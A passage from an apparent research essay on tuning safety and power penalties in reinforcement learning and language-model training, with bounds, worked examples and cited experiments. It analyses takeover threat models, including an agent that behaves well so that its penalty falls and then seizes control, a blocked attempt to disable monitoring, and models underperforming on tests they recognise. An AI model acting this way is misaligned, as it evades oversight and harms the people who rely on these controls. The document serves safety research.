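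These updates tend to overshoot because λ keeps rising as long as the cost is above the limit, even if the cost is already falling. By the time the cost reaches the limit, λ is higher than it needs to be, and the agent stays too cautious until λ falls. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes this instability as widely recognized even with a single multiplier, and worse when a neural network learns a multiplier for each state. PID control, a common remedy, also adjusts λ according to the size of the current violation and how fast the cost is changing. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) replaces PID control with a more elaborate controller that estimates disturbances and compensates for them.

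*Towards a Practical Understanding of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) measured how much the choice of λ matters. On eight simulated robot tasks, the researchers trained agents at 25 fixed values between 0.1 and 10. The best value varied with the task and the cost limit, and results at the same λ varied widely from run to run.

They then compared the best fixed value with the simple update and a PID version, and no method was consistently best. In a task where a robot drives to a goal past hazards, with a cost limit of 10, the simple update ended at an average cost of 9.1 and the PID version at 27.5. In a task where a four-legged robot must stay below a set speed, with a cost limit of 25, the simple update ended at 27.8 and the PID version at 18.6. Individual runs sometimes broke the limit even when the average met it. Spoor and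 colleagues ask whether practitioners should train with a stricter limit than the one they want.

Averages over time have a similar weakness. Wolf and colleagues point out that if a guarantee covers only the average over training, caution at one stage can offset violations at another, so the final agent may still exceed the limit.

### What the rule guarantees

Overman and Bayati apply the rule to a deployed agent that responds to a new λ immediately, with no retraining. Let λ₀ be the starting value and λ̄ the threshold at which the agent always falls back on the reference action. If λ₀ is no more than λ̄ + η, then over the first T steps

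average loss ≤ α + ((λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1) / T

The proof is short. Adding up all T updates gives a final value of

λ_T = λ₀ + η × (total loss − αT)

Rearranging this gives

average loss = α + (λ_T − λ₀) / (ηT)

The average loss can therefore stay well above α only if λ keeps rising. But once λ reaches λ̄, the agent takes the reference action, the loss is 0 and λ stops rising. A single step from below λ̄ can add at most η, so λ never exceeds λ̄ + η. Substituting this value for λ_T gives the bound.

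With λ₀ = 0, λ̄ = 1 and η = 0.1, the extra term is 11/T. It allows 11 percentage points above the target over 100 steps, but 0.11 points over 10,000. The bound holds for any sequence of situations, including one an adversary picks. Overman and Bayati also use the example of an agent that always has a tempting harmful action to show that nobody can improve the extra term by much. Starting from λ = 0 with α = 0.05, that agent would cause harm 11 times in a row before λ passed 1.

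A larger step size shortens this early phase. Lekeufack and colleagues tested the rule on a simulated robot crossing a busy plaza, where it adjusted how strongly the robot avoided pedestrians. The pedestrians' movements came from real video. With a step size of 50, the robot hit someone. With step sizes of 100, 500 and 1,000, it crossed without a collision in less than 18 seconds, while a robot at a fixed, very cautious setting never arrived.

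Overman and Bayati leave out the unit of power because the rule tunes λ anyway. If every penalty doubled, the same behavior would need only half the λ, and the updates would bring λ down to it. But the step size has to suit the scale of power. If designers measured power in units 100 times as large, λ̄ in the example would be 100. With η still at 0.1, the extra term would be 1,001/T, which is too large to guarantee anything for the first thousand steps. The updates also can't fully replace a unit that differs between situations, because the λ reached in one situation carries over to the next.

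The guarantee requires the reference action to be harmless in every situation and λ̄ to be finite. Overman and Bayati prove that λ̄ is finite when the sets of situations and actions are finite and every action other than the reference action has a positive penalty. If a harmful action has a penalty of zero, no value of λ deters it.

Finally, the designers have to observe the losses. Random errors mostly average out over time, and a delay of up to D steps adds only D/T to the bound. But if observed losses can be too low by σ every time, the bound rises by σ. If an agent hid all its harm, σ would equal 1 and the bound would be uninformative.

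### Tests in text games and a grid world

Overman and Bayati tested the rule in two text adventures, *Hero of Kendrickstone* and *Pendragon Rising*. They ran each setting 10 times for 100 steps, starting from λ = 0 with η = 0.1.

| Setting | *Kendrickstone*: violations | Reward | Highest λ | *Pendragon*: violations | Reward | Highest λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the reference action | 0% | 35.0 | – | 0% | 250.0 | – |
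| Target 5% | 6.2% | 39.5 | 0.82 | 6.1% | 316.2 | 0.89 |
| Target 10% | 10.9% | 49.0 | 0.57 | 8.2% | 332.2 | 0.76 |
| Target 15% | 12.7% | 55.5 | 0.49 | 12.0% | 343.3 | 0.71 |
| No penalty | 21.5% | 54.0 | – | 30.0% | 435.0 | – |

Violation rates came close to the targets in both games, and stricter targets led to a higher λ, as expected. Overman and Bayati suggest that the agent missed the 5% target in *Kendrickstone* because 100 steps were too few for the extra term to fade. The penalty reduced reward more in *Pendragon Rising*, where the agent kept about three-quarters of the unpenalized reward at the 10% target.

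The conditions suited the rule well. Each choice was followed immediately by a loss, which came from separate calls to the same language model that played the game. The reference action was whichever option had the fewest violations, so it was safe by construction. However, the proof assumes losses of at most 1, and a single choice could score higher because the loss counted kinds of violation.

A grid-world experiment compared the rule with a fixed λ. The agent did harm when it entered a cell with animals, which were common in summer and scarce in winter. The rule with a target of 22.5% and a fixed λ of 0.2 led to nearly the same violation rate. Under the rule, however, the agent earned a reward of 70 instead of 62, and its violation rate varied much less between runs.

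In a 70-step winter trial, the agent with the fixed λ waited for up to 33 steps in a row and visited 19 cells. The agent with the controller visited 36 cells but did almost three times as much harm, 55 compared with 19. Overman and Bayati consider this the right trade-off, since each winter violation harms fewer animals. The result also shows that α works as a budget, which the agent uses up even when conditions would let it do less harm.

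### Why a takeover cannot serve as feedback

Overman and Bayati acknowledge that the rule controls a long-run rate and is less suited to extremely rare catastrophes. The four-plan example shows why. Suppose the designers start at λ = 0.5, well inside the usable range, with η = 0.1 and α = 0.05. The agent chooses among the same four plans at every step, and each harmless step lowers λ by 0.005.

The agent starts with the useful plan. After 87 harmless steps, λ is 0.065 and the agent switches to the ambitious plan, which is also acceptable. After 98 harmless steps, λ is 0.01, below the 0.0125 threshold at which the takeover becomes the best plan, and the agent takes over at step 99. The high λ had kept the earlier steps harmless, but the rule lowered λ in response to that harmless record. One loss in 99 steps is an average of about 1%, so the agent has still met its 5% target.

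A smaller α only delays this. If α is one in a million, λ takes 4.9 million harmless steps to fall to the same point. Deployed language models process billions of queries a day (Jones, Tong et al., 2025, *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*), so with one update per query the delay could be less than a day. If α is 0, λ never falls, and the total loss can't exceed (λ̄ − λ₀)/η + 1 however long the agent runs. This usefully limits small accidents, but λ still rises only after harm, so an agent that starts with λ too low can take over at the first opportunity.

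After the takeover at step 99, the rule would raise λ to 0.105, which makes the useful plan the best one again. But by then the agent may control whatever sets λ or reports losses. The assumption about the reference action also fails, because doing nothing after a takeover leaves the agent in control. The loss then either stays at 1 whatever the agent does, which contradicts the assumption, or drops to 0 even though the harm continues.

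Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, explain that learning by trial and error works only if catastrophe is impossible. An agent can make any number of mistakes while its average loss goes to zero. Instead of average loss, they consider the chance of avoiding catastrophe for the whole period, which is the product of the chances of avoiding it at each step. If every step has a 0.1% risk, the chance of getting through 1,000 steps is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. People also see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was. A step with a 0.1% risk usually looks the same as a step with none, so λ falls by the same amount after both.

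### How little a harmless record proves

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a harmless record should change people's beliefs. Suppose the rate of harm is either p or some lower rate rp. After n independent tests without harm, the odds in favor of the higher rate should change by a factor of

((1 − p) / (1 − rp))ⁿ

With 520 tests and rates of 0.1% and 0.05%, this factor is 0.77, where 1 would mean no evidence. Halving the odds takes roughly ln 2 / (p(1 − r)) tests, which is about 1,400 for these rates and 1.4 million if both rates are a thousand times lower. The update lowers λ by ηα after each harmless step, however little evidence that step provides about rare harms.

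At such low rates, a single harmful outcome is much stronger evidence than a clean record. With 520 tests and a higher rate of one in 100,000, Kaur finds that one harmful outcome provides about 266 times as much information as a clean record. After a takeover, though, it would be too late to use that information.

Designers can't easily get a suitable α from data. Aircraft designers aim for fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours, which *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) describes as a target for the safety argument rather than a measured rate. The paper adds that AI alignment lacks the data to calculate a comparable number.

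### Near-misses

*A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) argues that people could identify a loss of control only after containment had become difficult or impossible, so they have to predict it from warning signs. Designers could use such signs as the loss that adjusts λ. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) defines a near-miss as an unwanted, unplanned event that causes no loss but could have caused one under different conditions. For example, a separate safeguard might block an agent's attempt to switch off a monitoring system. If the blocked attempt counts as a loss of 1, λ rises while people are still in control.

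The guarantee then limits the rate of near-misses. How well it protects against catastrophes depends on how often a near-miss becomes a catastrophe. If one in 1,000 does, and near-misses occur at a target rate of 1% of steps, the agent causes a catastrophe about once every 100,000 steps. The chance of at least one catastrophe in 100,000 steps is 63%.

In other fields, engineers can estimate this link. For car crashes, *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (2025) describes a method that uses the time between one road user leaving a spot and another reaching it. A crash counts as a gap below zero, so analysts can fit a curve to the smallest gaps and estimate how often crashes would happen. *SCARCE* (2026) builds on subset simulation, which breaks a rare failure into a chain of more common events and multiplies their probabilities. If each of six stages has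 a one-in-ten chance of following the one before it, the failure has a one-in-a-million chance. But experts usually have to design the stages.

A takeover may have no stages that people can observe. In the four-plan example, the agent moves directly from an acceptable plan to a takeover. A capable agent also has a reason to avoid near-misses, because a failed attempt raises λ and good behavior lowers it. If it plans far enough ahead, it may behave well for 98 steps so that λ is low when it attempts a takeover at step 99.

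A reviewer's objection to a proposed plan could also count as a loss, before the agent has done anything. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025), Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do and gets no other feedback. They prove that, in the worst case, an agent that asks less and less often is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behavior is simple enough to learn, and an action that is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones, the agent's total risk approaches the mentor's even as its questions become rare. This helps set λ only if the reviewer can recognize a takeover plan, and a plan that begins like good factory management might pass.

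### Simulated tests

In a simulation, designers remain in control even if the agent takes over. Lekeufack and colleagues describe a version of their method for this setting. Restated for a penalty, designers run n tests and choose the lowest λ at which the average loss is no more than

ε − (1 − ε)/n

The expected loss in the next case is then at most ε. For ε = 1% and 1,000 tests, no more than 9 tests may end in harm. For ε = one in a million, designers need at least 999,999 tests, all harmless.

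The proof assumes that the next case is statistically similar to the test cases and that raising λ never increases the loss. A power penalty can violate the second condition, because a fairly high λ may make the agent switch to a catastrophic plan that needs little power.

Jones and colleagues use far fewer tests. For each query, they measure the probability that a language model produces a harmful answer, even if it usually refuses. They extrapolate from the ten highest probabilities to a much larger number of queries. When they used 900 queries to predict the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. They also forecast power-seeking actions this way.

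But the method assumes that the test queries and the real ones come from the same source. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) finds that even small changes to a query can affect the distribution of a model's answers.

Tests that tempt the agent directly can be more informative. In one of Kaur's examples, a test draws harmful behavior from 90% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones. A single harmless result then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 ordinary prompts at a harm rate of one in 1,000. Kaur also warns that models can deliberately underperform on tests they recognize. If an agent behaved well in every simulation because it recognized the tests, λ would keep falling until a real takeover became worthwhile to the agent.

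### A floor under λ

Designers can also stop λ from falling below a fixed value:

new λ = max(floor, λ + η × (loss − α))

The update rule in Overman and Bayati's main algorithm sets no lower limit on λ, so a long harmless record could push λ below zero and turn the penalty into a bonus for departing from the reference action. Adding a floor doesn't weaken their bound on the average loss, because a floor can only raise λ.

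*Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) keeps λ between zero and a ceiling, the highest tested value up to which the agent still earns more than 75% of its unpenalized return. The ceiling was 1 in one environment and 30 in two others. This limit protects the agent's usefulness, but Overman and Bayati's guarantee would not hold if the ceiling were below λ̄, because λ might never get high enough to stop the harm.

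In the four-plan example, a floor of 0.05 stops λ's decline after 90 harmless steps. The agent is then following the ambitious plan, and further harmless steps never make the takeover attractive. But only the floor protects against a takeover, and the updates just adjust how the agent handles smaller harms. To choose the floor, designers need the same threshold calculation as for a fixed λ. Like a fixed λ, the floor can also become too low as the agent improves, and designers would have to raise it in time without any harmful outcome to prompt them.

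## Penalty weights in trained models under stronger optimization

There is no public account of a developer training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) with an explicit power penalty, but such a model may exist because developers publish only part of their methods. The evidence on how penalty coefficients behave in trained systems comes mostly from penalties on other things, such as lane changes, broken rules and drift from an earlier version of a model. The SafeLife experiments come closest to a power penalty because they penalized changes in attainable utility, but only in a grid-world game and for a randomly generated auxiliary reward.

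### Weights that fail as the agent improves

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (2022), Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt trained agents on nine proxy rewards, flawed stand-ins for the true reward the designers care about. The agents controlled simulated traffic, set pandemic restrictions, gave insulin to a diabetic patient or played an Atari game. The researchers made the agents' neural networks up to 10,000 times larger and scored each agent on both the proxy and the true reward.

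For five of the nine proxies, the true reward fell as the networks grew. In four of those cases it fell abruptly at a particular network size. In one traffic simulation, the proxy was average speed and the true goal was a short commute. Small networks let a car merge from the ramp, which slowed the highway a little. Larger networks stopped the car on the ramp, which raised the average speed but kept the people in the car from ever getting to work.

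In that example the designers measured the wrong thing. Four of the other proxies are closer to the case of a coefficient set too low, because they measured the right things but gave one of them too little weight. Only one of the four failed as the networks grew, a traffic reward with too small a penalty for changing lanes, and it failed abruptly. The other three held up at every size tested, but longer training exposed a second failure in the Atari game, where the penalty for jerky movement was too small. The true reward there rose with the proxy at first and then declined.

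So an underweighted penalty doesn't always fail when the agent improves, but when it does, earlier results may show no sign of the problem. Similarly, the agent in the four-plan example behaves acceptably until λ crosses the threshold for a takeover. Pan and colleagues tested several automatic detectors that compare a new agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent. On one task, the best detectors ranked a bad agent as more suspicious than a good one 89% of the time. But every detector scored below 60% on at least one task, and guessing would score 50%.

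### Drift from a reference model

Developers often train language models on the scores of a reward model, a second network that predicts which answers people will prefer. Its predictions contain errors, and training can exploit them. A common safeguard is to penalize the model for drifting away from the version that existed before this training:

proxy reward − λ × KL

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the trained model's answers have drifted from those of its earlier version. It is the natural logarithm of how many times more likely an answer has become, averaged over the answers the trained model gives. KL measures unfamiliar behavior rather than power, although its formula resembles a power penalty with the earlier version as the reference action.

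Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens as training pushes harder on the proxy. Human judgments are expensive, so they let a large "gold" reward model stand in for people. They trained smaller proxy reward models on its judgments, optimized language models against the proxies, and checked the results with the gold model. The gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of KL, the gold score under reinforcement learning followed

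d × (α − β ln d)

where α and β depend on the proxy. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at ln d = α/β − 1. The score is back at its starting level when ln d = α/β, where d is e times as large as at the peak and KL is about 7.4 times as large. Beyond that point, the formula predicts that the model is worse than if nobody had trained it on the proxy at all.

A KL penalty did little to change this. At any given amount of drift, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty had the same effect as stopping the training early. It also raised the proxy score for the same drift, which made the model look better even though its gold score had not improved. Gao and colleagues therefore set the penalty coefficient to zero in their other experiments, though they caution that the result may depend on their training settings.

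A fixed penalty can also lag behind the strength of the search. Gao and colleagues tried another method, in which the model writes n answers and the proxy picks the best one. The drift is then

KL = ln n − (n − 1)/n

Increasing the number of candidates 60-fold, from 1,000 to 60,000, raises KL from 5.9 to 10.0, so at a fixed λ the penalty is only 1.7 times as large.

Gao and colleagues found that a bigger language model did not make things worse, however. Models with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, optimized against the same proxy, reached their best gold scores at nearly the same KL and had about the same gap between proxy and gold scores. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that a curve of the same form fits methods that train directly on people's choices, with no separate reward model. In that work, smaller models relied more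 on simple features such as answer length.

These results count against the idea that a more capable model always needs a larger coefficient, but they cover a narrow range. The models differ only fivefold in size, both are far weaker than current ones, and neither could do anything drastic by writing an answer. Gao and colleagues also note that a very small, well-aimed change to a model could alter its behavior substantially while using little KL. A power penalty has the same weakness when a catastrophic plan has low measured power.

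### Errors too large for the penalty

Whether a KL penalty can contain a flawed reward depends on how common very large errors in the reward are. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) find that if the errors are light-tailed, meaning their probability falls quickly as their size grows, loosening the penalty lets the best policy achieve as much real value as designers want. If the probability falls slowly (heavy-tailed errors), some policies earn an arbitrarily high proxy reward but are no more useful than the original model.

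For example, suppose a model learns to give one rare, worthless answer 1% of the time because the proxy overrates it. If the proxy's errors follow a bell curve, an error of 10 has a probability of about 8 in 10²⁴. In the heavy-tailed case, an error of size z has a probability of 1/z³.

| Errors | Size of the error | Extra proxy reward | KL | λ needed to deter it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve | 5 | 0.05 | 0.095 | 0.53 |
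| Bell curve | 10 | 0.1 | 0.48 | 0.21 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000 | 10 | 0.15 | 66 |
| Heavy-tailed | 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 0.36 | 28,000 |

When errors follow the bell curve, larger ones are easier to deter because they are so rare that producing them takes a lot of KL. But with heavy tails, an error 1,000 times as large needs only about twice as much KL, so the required λ rises without limit as the model gets better at finding extreme errors. Capping the proxy reward removes this problem, just as capping the task reward removes the same problem in the bound B/κ.

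Kwa and colleagues adapted a search method to look for heavy-tailed errors in existing reward models, and the results were consistent with light tails. They think this may not last, because heavy-tailed quantities are common in the real world and future rewards may depend on them.

Changing what the penalty measures can help more than raising λ. Laidlaw and colleagues, in *Correlated Proxies*, derive a coefficient from the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. In a simplified version of the argument, designers rescale both rewards so that, under a reference policy, each has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If their correlation is r, which must be positive, then

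proxy = r × (true reward) + √(1 − r²) × error

where the error also has an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A new policy can shift the average error by at most √χ², where χ² (the chi-squared divergence) is another measure of how far the policy has moved from the reference. Solving for the true reward gives

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √χ²) / r

An agent that maximizes the right-hand side of the bound is maximizing the proxy minus a penalty of √(1 − r²) times √χ². The coefficient √(1 − r²) is 0.44 when the correlation r is 0.9 and 0.87 when r is 0.5. It doesn't have to rise as the optimizer gets stronger, because the bound holds for every policy.

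In the heavy-tailed example, the √χ² penalty far exceeds the extra reward. For an error of 1,000, √χ² is about 316, so a coefficient of 0.44 gives a penalty of about 139, compared with an extra reward of 10. For an error of 1,000,000, the penalty is about 4.4 million, compared with an extra reward of 10,000.

But designers have to know r, and for that they need the true reward for a good sample of behavior. A high correlation is also not enough without the penalty. Pan and colleagues found that agents exploited most of the flawed proxies even though the proxy and the true reward were clearly correlated, and that the correlation was lower after training than before.

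The method also has a problem when used to penalize power. If the reference policy never takes over, the penalty on a takeover would be infinite, as designers want, but so would the penalty on any useful plan that the reference policy never tries. The agent could recombine familiar behavior but could not do anything new.

### Raising λ during training

Turner and colleagues raised λ during training in SafeLife, although under the theory of power penalties designers should start with a high λ and lower it. The agent spent its first 1.1 million steps exploring and learning to estimate attainable utility for the auxiliary reward. Over the remaining 3.9 million steps, it trained on the penalized reward while λ rose linearly from 0.001 to 0.1.

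This is because an untrained agent incurs the penalty long before it learns to earn the reward. Suppose it completes a task worth 1 in only 1% of its attempts, and each attempt changes its attainable utility enough to incur a penalty of 0.05. Its average return per attempt is −0.04, so training teaches it to do nothing. With enough practice it might succeed 80% of the time and average 0.75, but it stops attempting the task before then. If λ starts at a hundredth of its final value, the untrained agent's average return is 0.0095, so it keeps attempting the task.

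An ideal planner would find the skilled plan immediately and act at either setting, but a trained agent can end up idle at a coefficient that the theory puts well inside the usable range. Starting with a low coefficient also has a drawback, because the agent is nearly unpenalized while it learns. Turner and colleagues note that AUP can still make serious mistakes during training. Those mistakes do no harm in a game, but a capable agent that is barely penalized for gaining power early in training could learn the habits that the later penalty is supposed to prevent.

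The next table gives the scores behind the earlier comparison of final values of λ. The last column is the side-effect score divided by the reward.

| Final λ | Task reward | Side-effect score | Side effects per unit of reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 31.4 | 4.25 | 0.135 |
| 0.1 | 30.9 | 2.19 | 0.071 |
| 0.5 | 12.1 | 0.99 | 0.082 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 0.34 | 0.106 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | – |

At a penalty weight of 0.1, the agent did the same work with about half the damage. At higher weights, total damage kept falling, but only because the agent did less work, and damage per unit of reward rose.

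On the SafeLife task with randomly spawning cells, the penalized agent earned 111% of the unpenalized agent's reward. A perfect planner couldn't earn more task reward with a penalty than without one, because without it the planner would already pick the plan with the most reward. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide the agent's learning.

The number of auxiliary functions mattered too. The penalty is an average over these functions, so adding more shouldn't make it systematically larger. But at a final λ of 0.1, the agent earned 30.9 with one function, 29.6 with two, 9.6 with four and 0.2 with eight. This surprised Turner and colleagues, who had seen no such effect in their earlier small grid worlds. Evidently, a λ that suits one version of the measure can leave the agent idle under another version that looks equivalent.

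### When the penalty is the only signal

Language models also become idle under a penalty. In the three penalty-only runs that *RLVP* reported in July 2026, researchers trained a model with 30 billion parameters to write proofs for the proof checker Lean and penalized each step that produced an error. Success fell to zero in all three runs. Although this penalty was for errors rather than power, doing nothing also minimizes a power penalty.

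A reward for success doesn't always prevent this, because many current training methods have the model attempt the same task several times and compare each attempt's reward with the group's average. If every attempt fails, the reward for success is the same for all of them and has no effect, so only the penalty distinguishes one attempt from another.

Suppose four attempts at a task fail and two of them also incur a penalty of λ. The scores are 0, 0, −λ and −λ, with an average of −λ/2. The unpenalized attempts are λ/2 above average and the penalized ones are λ/2 below. Many methods then divide these differences by the group's standard deviation, which is also λ/2, so the results are +1 and −1 whether λ is 0.01 or 100. On tasks the model can't yet do, λ therefore cancels out, and lowering it would not make the model any less cautious.

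A penalty can work well when the reward for success remains the main signal. *RLVP* reports that, on command-line tasks, a penalty on destructive commands cut violations from 3.7 to 0.7 per episode. The success rate stayed at roughly one in ten, and the model took more productive actions. The full method also gives credit for complying with a rule and includes a few demonstrations of how to comply.

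Those penalties came from fixed rules that a program could check, such as whether a command deletes files. No such rule exists for power, so the agent or another network would have to estimate it. On customer-service tasks, *RLVP* replaced a fixed rule with the model's own judgment of whether it had broken the rule. That judgment caught every violation, and about 6% of the violations it flagged were false. Under the fixed rule, the model averaged 0.38 violations per episode and succeeded a third of the time, with large differences between runs. Under its own judgment, it averaged 0.94 violations and never succeeded. If errors that small can undermine a penalty for breaking a simple rule, estimates of attainable utility may need to be very accurate.

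### Reward is not the model's goal

The thresholds derived for λ assume that the agent knows the penalized reward and picks the plan that maximizes it. Turner later warned against reading his own work on power penalties this way. He argued that reward doesn't specify a trained network's goals. During training, it strengthens or weakens whatever in the network produced the latest behavior, somewhat like a setting that controls how much the network learns from each example. The finished model may not pursue reward at all. Another researcher who had moved toward a similar view thought Turner had stated it far too strongly.

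On Turner's account, λ changes how hard training pushes against a behavior, and is not a penalty that the model looks up when it plans. Suppose designers penalize an agent every time it gives itself administrator rights. The agent might learn to avoid power in general, or only the few commands that triggered the penalty. It would behave the same in training either way, and no value of λ guarantees the first result. Designers also cannot change the finished model's behavior by changing λ unless they retrain it, whereas they can if a separate program computes the penalty and picks the action.

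Training also has no direct effect on behavior that never occurs during training. In another *RLVP* experiment, a model had to read an access file before it could change a protected document. The model never tried reading the file, so it never earned the credit offered for doing so, and its success rate stayed at zero. One demonstration fixed this. A penalty on takeovers would have the same problem. An agent that never attempts a takeover in training never incurs the penalty for one, however high λ is, and designers would have to hope that penalties for smaller gains in power carry over to takeovers.

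The risk of power-seeking may carry over to trained models better than the thresholds do. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence*, extends his results on power-seeking from perfect planners to many other ways of making decisions. It also describes a scenario in which trained agents develop goals such as staying in operation and gathering resources, because those goals went along with high reward in training. Turner states that the thesis does not offer a method that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power.

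### How soon a tested setting meets a stronger model

Designers who tune λ on one model will soon want to use it on a better one. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that a model completes half the time, measured by how long they take a skilled person. This length is called the model's time horizon. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon on METR's mostly software tasks is doubling about every 3.6 months. It was about an hour in March 2025, and by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a newer and harder set of tasks.

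At that rate, the horizon grows almost 80% during a three-month safety test and tenfold in a year. The trend seems more reliable than the individual measurements. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data to account for uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. Changing the 3.6-month doubling time by 10% in either direction gives annual growth of between 8-fold and 13-fold. The horizon of any single model could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, equivalent to more than four months of progress.

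Single releases can bring large changes too. METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and judged it a substantial step above Fable 5.1, an earlier Anthropic model, on tasks with checkable answers. The pace may be increasing. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports METR's estimate that capabilities at Anthropic are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Outsiders can't fully check this estimate because, as METR discloses in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

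A longer time horizon is not the same as more power, and multiplying the horizon by the same factor doesn't always represent the same gain in ability. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Nobody has measured how the reward a model could get from a takeover changes with its horizon.

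As an illustration, suppose the takeover's reward in the four-plan example grew in proportion to the time horizon while its measured power stayed the same. By the thresholds worked out earlier, a λ of 0.1 would fail in less than five months, and a λ of 0.5 would work for about a year. A month later, no λ would produce useful work without a takeover.
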